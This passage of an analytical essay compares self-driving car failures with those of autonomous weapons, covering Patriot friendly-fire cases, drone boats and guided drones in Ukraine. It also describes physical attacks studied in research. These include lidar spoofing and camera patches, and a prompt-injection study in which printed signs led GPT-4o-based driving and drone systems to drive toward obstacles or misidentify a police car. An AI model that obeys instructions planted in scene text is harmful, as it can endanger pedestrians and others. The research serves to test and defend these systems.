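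One reason for the low average is that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory for a while, even if later frames don't show it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to make the system miss it in every frame. Suppose the system misses an altered sign in 90 percent of frames, and each frame's result is independent of the others. The chance that it misses the sign 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Real frames resemble one another, so the true chance would be higher.

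Memory has the opposite effect on a false sign. If the software mistakes a harmless poster for a speed limit sign in only 10 percent of looks, it has an 88 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 looks, and it then stores a sign that does not exist.

The researchers tested the cars in sunshine at 5 miles an hour. At that speed a camera captures six times as many images of a sign as it would at 30, which makes the sign harder to hide. But good light and a slow approach also give the camera a clear view of the printed pattern, which may help the attacker. The result is strong evidence that published attacks do not automatically work on commercial products, but weaker evidence about how well they work at ordinary speeds.

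Attacks on vehicle recognition also work less well outside simulation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a computed camouflage pattern on a 1:18-scale model car. The pattern fooled three families of detectors between 66 and 73 percent of the time, less often than in simulation. The paper attributes the difference to mismatches between the simulated and real scenes.

### Lasers aimed at lidar

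A laser pointed at a lidar can overwrite the sensor's measurements if its light is stronger than the echoes of the lidar's own pulses. This attack, called spoofing, can add an object that is not there or remove one that is. Before 2025, researchers had shown it only at ranges up to 15 metres and against sensors moving at walking speed or slower.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that could track a car doing 60 kilometres an hour from 110 metres away. On a private road, they drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar toward a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car doing 60 kilometres an hour can barely stop in that distance, even if it brakes instantly.

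The attack was weaker against a newer lidar that marks its pulses to recognise its own echoes. The researchers had to develop a new method for this sensor. At 60 kilometres an hour, the new method worked every time down to 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The attack may have made no difference at that closer range, because the detection software found the pedestrian only 49 percent of the time there even without the laser.

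Sato and colleagues also attacked a test vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without interference, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. When they hid the inflatable car from the vehicle's lidar, the vehicle drove into it. When they created a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed still throughout the attack. These tests are more convincing than any count of misread images because the vehicle crashed. But it was travelling at 5 kilometres an hour in the removal test and up to 15 in the false-wall test, and its lidar was an older type. Newer sensors that vary the timing of their pulses block the false-wall attack.

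The researchers believe that a crash at high speed is "very likely to be feasible". They showed that they could hide a pedestrian from a fast car and that a slow vehicle would hit what it could not detect, but they did not combine the two. They acknowledge that their equipment is expensive and that robotaxi companies may have their own defences. They warned the companies before publishing.

Other attacks need less equipment or have a different target. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary mirrors to add or remove objects in lidar data, and disrupted Autoware's object detection. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked the software that uses lidar to work out where a car is. In tests on real ground vehicles, the attack caused three popular programs of this kind to make position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

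A Waymo combines lidar with cameras and radar, which may be its best protection. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, lists the conditions under which hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision. These include that the software must rely mainly on lidar when it combines data from the sensors, and that the attack must continue almost without a break while the car is close to the object.

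The protection a car gets from having several sensors depends on how it combines them. If it brakes when any one of three sensors detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool all three to hide an obstacle but only one to fake one. If it brakes only when its sensors agree, as the Teslas did in the trailer crashes, an attacker can hide an obstacle by fooling one sensor but has to fool all of them to fake one. As with the detection threshold, designers can make one kind of attack harder by making the other easier.

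### Models that read text

Some newer driving software uses vision-language models that can read, which gives attackers a new way to interfere. In chatbots, prompt injection means putting instructions into text that the model was only supposed to process. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put such instructions on printed signs.

One of their tests used DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about pictures from six cameras, then has it choose an action. In a typical scene, pedestrians are crossing in front of the car and the right answer is to brake. The researchers used a program to choose the wording and appearance of a misleading sign, then added the sign to real driving photographs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 82 percent of the time on photographs that had not been used to design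 the sign, compared with 2 percent when there was no sign.

They also printed signs and placed them in a corridor where a small robot car faced an obstacle. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 88 percent of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 93 percent when it stood to one side, compared with 4 percent without a sign. In one case, the model's written reasoning was that the car might hit something, but that the sign was evidence it was safe to proceed.

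InternVL, a smaller model with downloadable weights, was worse at the task but harder to hijack. In the DriveLM test, it gave the attacker's answer 51 percent of the time with the sign, but 33 percent of the time even without it. In the corridor, the signs raised its error rate from 17 percent to 54 or 42 percent, depending on their position. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads better. If so, the same ability that helps a model with unusual scenes also exposes it to attack, and better reading alone will not solve the problem. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, which may be better at ignoring such signs.

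The researchers did not test a commercial car. A plain sign with an obvious command sometimes failed to mislead the model, which correctly stopped for pedestrians. DriveLM also lacks a separate validation layer like Waymo's, which might reject a command to drive into people even if a sign had led the model to choose it. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes the team's plans for defences, including ways to authenticate written instructions before a machine acts on them.

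Another of their tests is closer to the worry about weapons. A drone in a simulated search had to find a particular police force's patrol car. When a civilian car carried a misleading label, GPT-4o accepted the car as the police car in 91 percent of unfamiliar images. It never made that mistake without the label.

Driving networks that don't rely on written reasoning have similar weaknesses. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used changing visual patterns to steer a small test vehicle, and succeeded in both settings it tried. In simulation, patterns designed for one driving model also worked on two others at least 79 percent of the time. *Off the Rails* (2026) had more modest results with a fixed pattern. In one recorded drive, two planning networks' collision rates doubled from 16.7 to 33.3 percent, but neither network left the road or drove the wrong way. Collisions in one and then two of six scenes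 would give those percentages, so the doubling may rest on very few events. The planners also collided in a sixth of scenes without any attack, which makes them a poor stand-in for a car that carries passengers.

### Why there are so few attacks on roads

Almost all the documented hostile acts against driverless cars have been crude, such as blocking them with cones, throwing eggs at them, slashing their tyres, spraying them with graffiti and setting them on fire. No criminal appears to have used a computed pattern or a laser to make one crash on a public road. A few attempts may have gone unnoticed, since an attacker could remove a sign afterwards and the company would be unable to explain the car's mistake. But somebody would probably have caught one if such attacks were common.

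This may be partly because the attacks are difficult, as the tests on commercial cars suggest. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone has a reason to try. An attacker would gain nothing from crashing a stranger's taxi and would risk prison, and someone who only wants to damage a car can throw a rock. Even the cone protesters wanted publicity and took care not to hurt anyone.

The crash rates therefore come from driving in which *a*, the share of encounters that an opponent controls, was close to zero. Waymo's fleet covers about four million miles a week, so it drove roughly 50 million miles in the three months when the man in Denver stopped its cars about 30 times. Such a record gives a very good estimate of the formula's first term but almost no information about the second.

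In war, *a* would be much larger. An enemy gains from making a weapon fail, does not fear arrest, and may be able to practise on a captured copy. Armies also have long experience of deceiving each other's sensors and soldiers. The shortage of attacks on taxis reflects the motives of people on city streets, so it is poor evidence about how often an enemy would try or succeed. The laboratory successes are not conclusive either, because most of them involved research software, slow vehicles or a single sensor, and a military system might have better defences than a family car.

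## Failures and successes of military autonomy that test the comparison

Taxi crashes and laboratory attacks are only indirect evidence about how a machine will perform in war. Armed forces have used highly automated weapons since the 1980s, and some of these weapons' failures are public. The best documented are two cases in which the Patriot, an American air defence system, shot down allied aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire missiles at those classified as threats.

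### A jet that met the criteria for a missile

Late on March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, the crew of a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and on the crew's screen it appeared to be coming straight at them.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry into the shootdown. The computer recognised missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, using criteria that people had programmed into it. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought they should have been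 much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The battery's computer would not have labelled the Tornado a hostile missile if the aircraft had answered its identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, an automatic radio query to which allied aircraft reply. The Tornado didn't answer, and the board concluded that its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of query that all coalition aircraft used. Because the computer treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, an ordinary electrical fault made the wrong label more likely.

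The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

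The closest driving case is the Uber crash, which was also caused in large part by written rules about labels. But the label the Patriot assigned was itself a reason to fire. Jets descend toward their own bases every day, so the situation was no more unusual than a pedestrian crossing mid-block.

Investigators disagreed about how much the machine was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors. More reliable radios would solve the problem if the American account is right, but under the British account, the next aircraft to lose its transponder on a similar path would be in the same danger.

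### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Patriots also did their job. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or one for about every 20,000 flights. The Patriots engaged only 11 targets in all, so 18 percent of their targets were friendly. That share was high because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles, just as a car makes false stops because harmless signals greatly outnumber real obstacles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and nothing else had changed, only about one target in 450 would have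 been friendly.

The rate per flight is only a rough guide, because many aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. Still, the task force's explanation fits the numbers. The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which a heavy missile attack would require, but this war had few missiles and many allied aircraft. Under those conditions, a classifier with the same error rate is far less trustworthy when it identifies a target as a missile.

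Some accounts give a higher share of errors. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. In one of the three, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. The Patriot fired nothing, and a human made the final mistake.

### A safeguard that opened fire

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before a Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, 2003, this safeguard contributed to the death of a US Navy pilot.

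In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened. Electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create such "ghost tracks". An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once, and one did. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and homed in on an F/A-18 that happened to be there.

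According to a news report in the AI Incident Database on Central Command's findings, however, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. If Hawley is right instead, the computer reported an object that did not exist, and a better way of telling jets from missiles might not have helped.

The false track is the military equivalent of phantom braking, with much worse consequences. The failure that followed is more like Waymo's school-bus fault, in which an older feature and a new release interacted badly. It made sense to use automatic mode during a missile attack and standby after a mistake, but the combination meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

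Hawley calls the Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", though his account involves no neural network. The Patriot's designers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot mattered less than a missed warhead. The Patriot worked lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode, but it came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War. Tesla drivers similarly used Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, for which the company had not designed it.

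Hawley had warned about overreliance on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army later changed the Patriot's controls and training, and accepted that the system could be wrong. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when a test departed from its script. The school bus problem had also continued after repairs.

Holding the Patriot back is also dangerous. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, and it was luck that Iraq fired no more. In 1991, a Patriot had failed to intercept a missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Machine Failing*, a timing error in the software made tracking less precise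 the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not expect the unusual input in this case, which was a computer left running for so long without a restart.

### A target seen from above

A US Air Force test gives much better support to the usual claim that learned systems are brittle on unusual inputs. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 news article, reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental target recognition program. The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. With data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", according to Simpson.

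The 90 percent figure was the program's own confidence in its answers on the new data. People sometimes mistakenly retell this as testers believing the program was 90 percent accurate. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

Overconfidence matters because people or software may use the confidence figure to decide whether to attack. The rule for braking, *p* × *M* greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, also works for firing if *p* is the probability that the target is real, *M* the harm of letting it go and *F* the harm of attacking something else. If *p* is 0.9, attacking is the better choice as long as a mistaken attack is less than nine times as harmful as a missed target. If *p* is really 0.25, the limit is one third. A commander who trusted the program's figure would therefore accept mistaken attacks up to 27 times as harmful as the rule allows.

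The road case most like this one is the first Tesla trailer crash, in which the camera software had learned to recognize vehicles mainly from behind. The Air Force's program had learned to recognize a missile from one angle and failed from another. More varied examples might fix both errors, but they are harder to get for weapons. Anyone can photograph pedestrians from every side, but developers get few chances to photograph Chinese and Russian missiles that way. They can partly fill the gap with artificial images.

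This evidence, though, is one general's spoken summary of one experiment. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell which change made the program perform worse. The article doesn't give the number of images or separate missiles that the program overlooked from objects it mistook for missiles. The program was also experimental, and image recognition has improved greatly since 2021.

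More recent Air Force tests involved software that plans attacks rather than recognising targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that AI produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of them would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that led the tests, said people would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that officials were pleased overall. People who have to check plans that arrive so quickly may soon have little time and good reason to trust the machine, as the Patriot crew did.

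### Drone boats off California

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous speedboats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit the stalled one in the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained video of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat was going at high speed and hit a wave as it approached.

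A few weeks earlier, another autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but he declined medical attention. Reuters' only source for the causes, an unnamed person with direct knowledge, blamed both incidents on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separately supplied autonomy software. The Pentagon suspended a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

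The public evidence does not show why the second boat ran into the first, which was large and stationary. It may have failed to detect the first boat, detected it but predicted that it would move on, or lost contact with the software that was meant to steer it. Uncommanded acceleration with a person nearby looks more like the Cruise car moving off after its crash, although the Cruise car was following its protocol and the boat apparently was not.

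More than a dozen other boats broke down and stopped during a Navy exercise in May 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. They depended on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that crews were still towing boats to shore at 9 the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril maintained that such setbacks are normal in weapons development and reveal no underlying flaw.

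In August 2025, a Starlink satellite outage left two dozen Navy drone boats adrift for almost an hour, according to internal documents cited in Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. This closely resembles the San Francisco power cut that stranded Waymo's cars, because in each case many machines needed the same outside help at the same time. An enemy would also try to cut the boats' link deliberately.

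As far as outsiders can tell, the problems in these reports were mostly in the links between components and between boats and shore. None of the reports describes a neural network misreading a strange scene. They therefore give some support to engineers who locate brittleness in the connections between modules, and little to the idea that learned perception is the main weakness.

The news from 2026 is better, though much of it comes from the Navy and its suppliers. In July, the type of boat made by BlackSea, one of the two companies whose boats collided in 2025, took part in its first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, 2026). The shipbuilder HII announced that two of its autonomous boats had completed sea tests, some led by the government and some in degraded conditions (MarineLink, *Romulus USV Passes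 Critical Military Test*, 2026). Seven companies tested uncrewed vessels at sea over the summer (CIMSEC, *Prototype Warfare*, 2026). By late October, the Navy had sent a medium-sized drone vessel on deployment for the first time (Seck, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, 2026). These are signs of progress, but they don't give a failure rate. To compare the boats with Waymo's cars, an analyst would need their hours at sea and a full count of faults.

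### The last stretch in Ukraine

The strongest evidence that autonomy can work in combat comes from small attack drones in Ukraine. A pilot normally flies such a drone by watching its video feed, and loses control if the enemy jams the radio link. Terminal guidance takes over for the last part of the flight. A speaker in *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a discussion at the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an add-on module that can be just a camera and a chip. Software helps the operator recognise an object and lock on to it, and the drone then flies itself to the target.

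*Engines of war* cites CSIS figures showing that pilots flying drones by hand hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time, and that guidance can raise this to 70 to 80 percent. The guidance can take control two kilometres or more from the target, depending on conditions. At the middle of each range, a unit would need about seven manually flown drones for each hit, or one or two guided ones. Breaking Defense (2025), also drawing on CSIS's research, reports a three- to fourfold improvement, which is at the low end of what those ranges imply.

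Ukrainian commanders seem to have believed in the improvement. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones contracted in 2024 had AI guidance, but that the government wanted it in roughly half of those bought in 2025. An army at war has a strong reason to drop equipment that doesn't work. According to TechCrunch, Ukraine stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after they crashed and missed their targets.

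These results count against a simple version of the argument from cars. The guided drones operate in rough country against an enemy trying to make them fail, yet they reportedly do much better than human pilots alone. This is partly because the enemy was jamming the radio link and autonomy removed that weakness, whereas California's roads had no jamming for autonomy to overcome.

The software's task is also much narrower than driving. A human finds and identifies the target, so the drone does not have to classify a missile from a new angle. It only has to follow a target already chosen, which corresponds to the tracking and control steps in a car. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance among the specific, predictable tasks that are easiest to automate. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging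 AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own. A drone whose operator has to pick the target is therefore not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

Even this narrow task has limits. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tried was "still raw, unfinished tech". It did badly with moving targets, such as a vehicle crossing uneven ground. Such a vehicle probably bounces, turns and passes behind things, so its outline changes from one frame to the next. There is plenty of time for that to happen, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 72 seconds to cover the two kilometres.

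The average hit rate may hide this weakness, just as a taxi fleet's average crash rate can hide poor performance in floods. The hit rate would be high if most targets were parked vehicles or men in trenches, even if the guidance often lost moving trucks. Units may also give guided drones to their best pilots or save them for easier shots, which would raise the rate even if the software made no difference. A fair test would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to similar targets, but few armies would do this during a war.

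A hit rate also doesn't show how often a weapon strikes the wrong target, the error that most worries critics of autonomous weapons. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines an accident with such a weapon as harm to people whom nobody meant to harm, or harm at an unintended time or place. If an operator locks on to the wrong vehicle and the drone strikes a civilian car, the strike is an accident under this definition but may be recorded as a hit. A drone that misses and lands in an empty field lowers the hit rate, although it has caused no accident.

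### What secrecy leaves out

Outsiders have only partial information about most of these cases. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot findings but classified the full report. Central Command's public summary did not explain why the Patriot batteries had misidentified the F/A-18 (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). The Navy declined to comment on the boat collision. In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, released an unclassified version of a report on the Navy's autonomous systems that it had completed 15 months earlier (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*). The auditors mainly criticized the Navy for developing these systems too slowly.

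Military investigators also tend to focus less on design than the NTSB does. *Machine Failing* argues that officers who operate weapons usually run the inquiries and avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the weapons. Its best example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly reported that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending. The display did not show the rate of climb, though an engineer had argued years earlier that it should. The 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company that developed the system. Design faults in military systems may therefore be more common than the official findings suggest.

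Without such details, people guess, and they may blame a machine too readily. On March 2, 2026, during the US war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. Central Command first attributed the shootdown to "Kuwaiti air defenses" (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* named a Patriot missile as the likely cause. But people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet, which would have had a human pilot (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The official investigation was still open when these accounts appeared.

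If they are right, one human-flown aircraft may have shot down more friendly jets in one morning than the Patriots did in the 2003 campaign. That doesn't make the Patriot safe. Judging whether automation makes friendly fire more or less likely would require rates for both people and machines under similar conditions, and the published cases don't give either rate.

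## How far the lesson carries from roads to battlefields

The published military cases give no failure rates, so analysts still rely on evidence from self-driving cars to predict how autonomous weapons will fail, and they disagree about what that evidence shows. Some expect weapons to fail as cars do, or to perform worse. Others distrust the comparison, or use it to defend the weapons.

### The case that weapons will inherit the faults

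In her 2026 paper, Cummings argues that weapons will have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars because both depend on neural networks, which match patterns and handle unfamiliar events badly. She adds that designers had anticipated only the two smaller of her four crash categories, missed detections and planning mistakes. The other two, possible false detections and unexpected actions by others, make up 83 percent of the crashes in her data and emerged only after the cars were on public roads.

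She then extends the argument to generative AI, which she calls highly unsuitable for weapons because it cannot reliably reason about space, do mathematics or check its own work. This part of the paper is outdated. Its evidence dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns GPT-4 and older models. She cites a 2023 paper on programs that draw pictures from text for the claim that accuracy on spatial tasks reaches 53 percent at best. Models now solve open research problems in mathematics. A weaker version of her concern still holds, since even the best models of late 2026 are not fully consistent and still misread some pictures.

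Her conclusion doesn't depend on what she says about generative models. It also rests on a claim about perception and prediction in busy places, and on a claim that developers discover serious faults late. The first is weaker than she suggests, because nobody knows how many of her "possible" false detections were actually false. The second is well supported. Cruise, for example, didn't learn that its car could pull over with a person underneath until it happened.

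Cummings also ranks uses of AI by how much harm an error can do and by how much the output can vary for the same input, which engineers call non-determinism. She puts generative AI in weapons at the extreme of both scales. The second scale fits the military record poorly. The Patriot that shot down a British Tornado applied fixed criteria, so it would presumably have labeled the same flight path the same way every time. Cummings says most AI in today's weapons is also rule-based. For those weapons, the most relevant driving faults are those in written rules, such as Uber's rule for unidentified objects and Cruise's protocol after a side impact.

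She opposes a ban, partly because the same AI is used in household devices and airliners' path planners. That reason is weak because a treaty can forbid a use without forbidding the technology, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by banning chlorine as a weapon while letting waterworks use it. Her alternative is stronger. Because weapons move too fast for a person to oversee each decision, she wants people to certify the system beforehand, based on physical tests at ranges that several countries could share.

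### Why a weapon's failure could be larger

Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, expects worse from autonomous weapons than a repeat of the cars' faults. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he is concerned with what he calls damage potential, the harm a machine can do after it starts to go wrong and before a person can correct it. He assumes the weapon works properly in most conditions, so a low average error rate would not answer this concern.

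He compares radar-hunting weapons that could all carry the same seeker. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, circles for more than two and a half hours and dives into whatever radar it finds. If the seeker mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the Harpy has over 30 times as long as the HARM to come across one, though it can destroy only one. A drone that carried several missiles and needed no human approval could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

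Shared software makes this worse, because every weapon of a type has the same flaw. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. They will make about one wrong attack a day, and ten or more on the same day only about once in ten million days. Now suppose 1,000 identical weapons share a fault that makes them all attack the wrong target on one day in 1,000. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but the attacks come 1,000 at a time. Real weapons would rarely all meet the fault's trigger on the same day by chance, but an enemy who had found the trigger could expose many of them to it at once.

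Scharre's other reason is that opposing machines interact. On May 6, 2010, an automated sale set off high-speed trading programs, and the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10 percent within minutes, though investigators still dispute how much each cause contributed. Stock exchanges have since used circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. In war nobody has the authority to call a halt, and neither side can test its software against the other's beforehand. Driverless cars from different companies also meet on the road, but all of them are designed to avoid collisions.

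Large-scale failure of this kind remains a prediction. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, finds that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

### Two objections to arguing from cars

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) warns against using analogies for these weapons at all, because the choice of comparison can settle a legal question before anyone has examined the machine. If an autonomous weapon is like other weapons, it is lawful because someone can use it lawfully, but if it is like a soldier, it is unlawful because it cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets by itself. She finds that comparisons with child soldiers and animals also fail.

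Crootof was writing about law, but two of her complaints also apply to using crash records as evidence about weapons. An analogy can misstate the trait that matters, and it can limit what people imagine. Her example of the second is the phrase "driverless car", which makes people picture an ordinary car with an empty seat when the vehicles might work as parts of a connected road. Comparing weapons to cars could limit people's thinking in the same way. CSIS argues that the decision to strike is moving from the individual drone to software that directs many drones at once. A reconstruction of one car's crash at one crossing is little help in understanding such a system. The San Francisco power cut, when Waymos all over the city sent requests for help at the same time, is more relevant.

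Misstating the important trait is less dangerous in a prediction than in a legal ruling, because each part of a prediction can be checked separately. One comparison in Crootof's article passes such a check. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but used its own diesel tanks for the training. On the battlefield, the dogs sought the familiar smell of Soviet tanks instead of German ones, which ran on petrol. This was distribution shift in a weapon without software. The training examples were too narrow, as they were for the Tesla that had learned to recognize vehicles mainly from behind.

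In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the philosopher Aron Dombrovszki argues that almost every objection to autonomous weapons also applies to self-driving cars, which most people welcome. Both can malfunction or be hacked. He thinks a faulty car may even be worse, because it drives among civilians while a weapon would operate only in militarised zones. He also does not accept that telling civilians from combatants is harder than city driving, where a car has to read a police officer's gestures and allow for people who break the rules.

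He is right that "machines make mistakes" is no objection by itself. But people who judge self-driving cars and autonomous weapons differently need not be biased if the evidence differs. When he wrote, neither technology had much of a safety record. Waymo's cars now have one covering hundreds of millions of miles, and no autonomous weapon has a comparable record. His focus on militarised zones also leaves out wars fought in towns, where civilians often remain.

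A more basic difference is that a car can treat everything solid as something to avoid, while a weapon has to hit some people and spare others, so it has no such cautious label to fall back on. Dombrovszki concedes in a footnote that enemies use camouflage and deception. He thinks this doesn't affect the line between civilians and combatants, because everyone wants that line to be clear. But a fighter dressed as a civilian wants it to be unclear, and Dombrovszki himself mentions guerrillas who wear no uniform.

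### Three weapons compared with a car

The term "autonomous weapon" covers machines with very different jobs, so the comparison below uses three specific examples. The first column covers a gun that defends a ship against missiles, such as the Phalanx, which can fire by itself while a crew member can veto it. The second covers a loitering munition, such as the Harpy, over open country. The third covers a hypothetical armed robot that chooses its own targets in a town.

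"Stronger" means the weapon should have more trouble than a car, "weaker" means the cars' faults matter less for the weapon, and "reversed" means the weapon has an advantage over a car.

| | Ship's gun | Loitering munition | Robot in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, mapped area | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger |
| Clutter and damaged sensors | Weaker in open ocean, stronger near air traffic | Weaker | Stronger |
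| Feedback | Weaker for false alarms | Stronger for wrong targets | Stronger |
| An opponent | Stronger | Stronger | Much stronger |
| Lost communications | Little change | Reversed for hits, stronger for wrong targets | Stronger |
| A safe default | Stronger | Reversed | Reversed if no soldiers depend on it |
| Visible category | Weaker | Weaker for radars, stronger for trucks and people | Much stronger |

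These are judgements, and a particular design could move any of them.

### Maps, clutter and feedback

In a chapter first published in 2017 and reprinted in Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), Cummings herself explains why flying is easier than driving. She writes that a drone can navigate with a map of routes, tall obstacles and forbidden zones, plus radar to check which altitudes are clear. A car must also track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and predict where each will be in a few seconds. A munition flying a few hundred metres up has little need to do this.

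In the same chapter, Cummings argues that the advantage disappears when the drone picks a target. She thought a missile could already hit a fixed target on a military base, but that identifying a particular truck with particular people in it was "multiple orders of magnitude" harder than telling a car from a bicycle. Her figures for image recognition are long out of date, and she cites the Tempe crash as a failure to detect the pedestrian, which investigators later disproved. Neither problem undermines her distinction between flying to a place and deciding what to hit there.

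A ship's gun barely needs a map, since it guards the space around its own ship. A robot in a town needs a good map but can't count on having one, because shelling can change a street in an afternoon. Maps can cause trouble even on ordinary roads. Waymo surveys its streets in advance, but a single wrong map label still helped cause the Cruise car to drive off with a woman underneath it.

Clutter matters partly because it increases the number of harmless things a weapon has to classify, as crowded airspace did for the Patriots in Iraq. In a town with 99 civilians to every fighter, a program that recognised nearly all the fighters and misidentified only 1 percent of the civilians as fighters would still select about as many civilians as fighters. The problem is much smaller for a ship in mid-ocean, but it grows if the ship sails near an airport.

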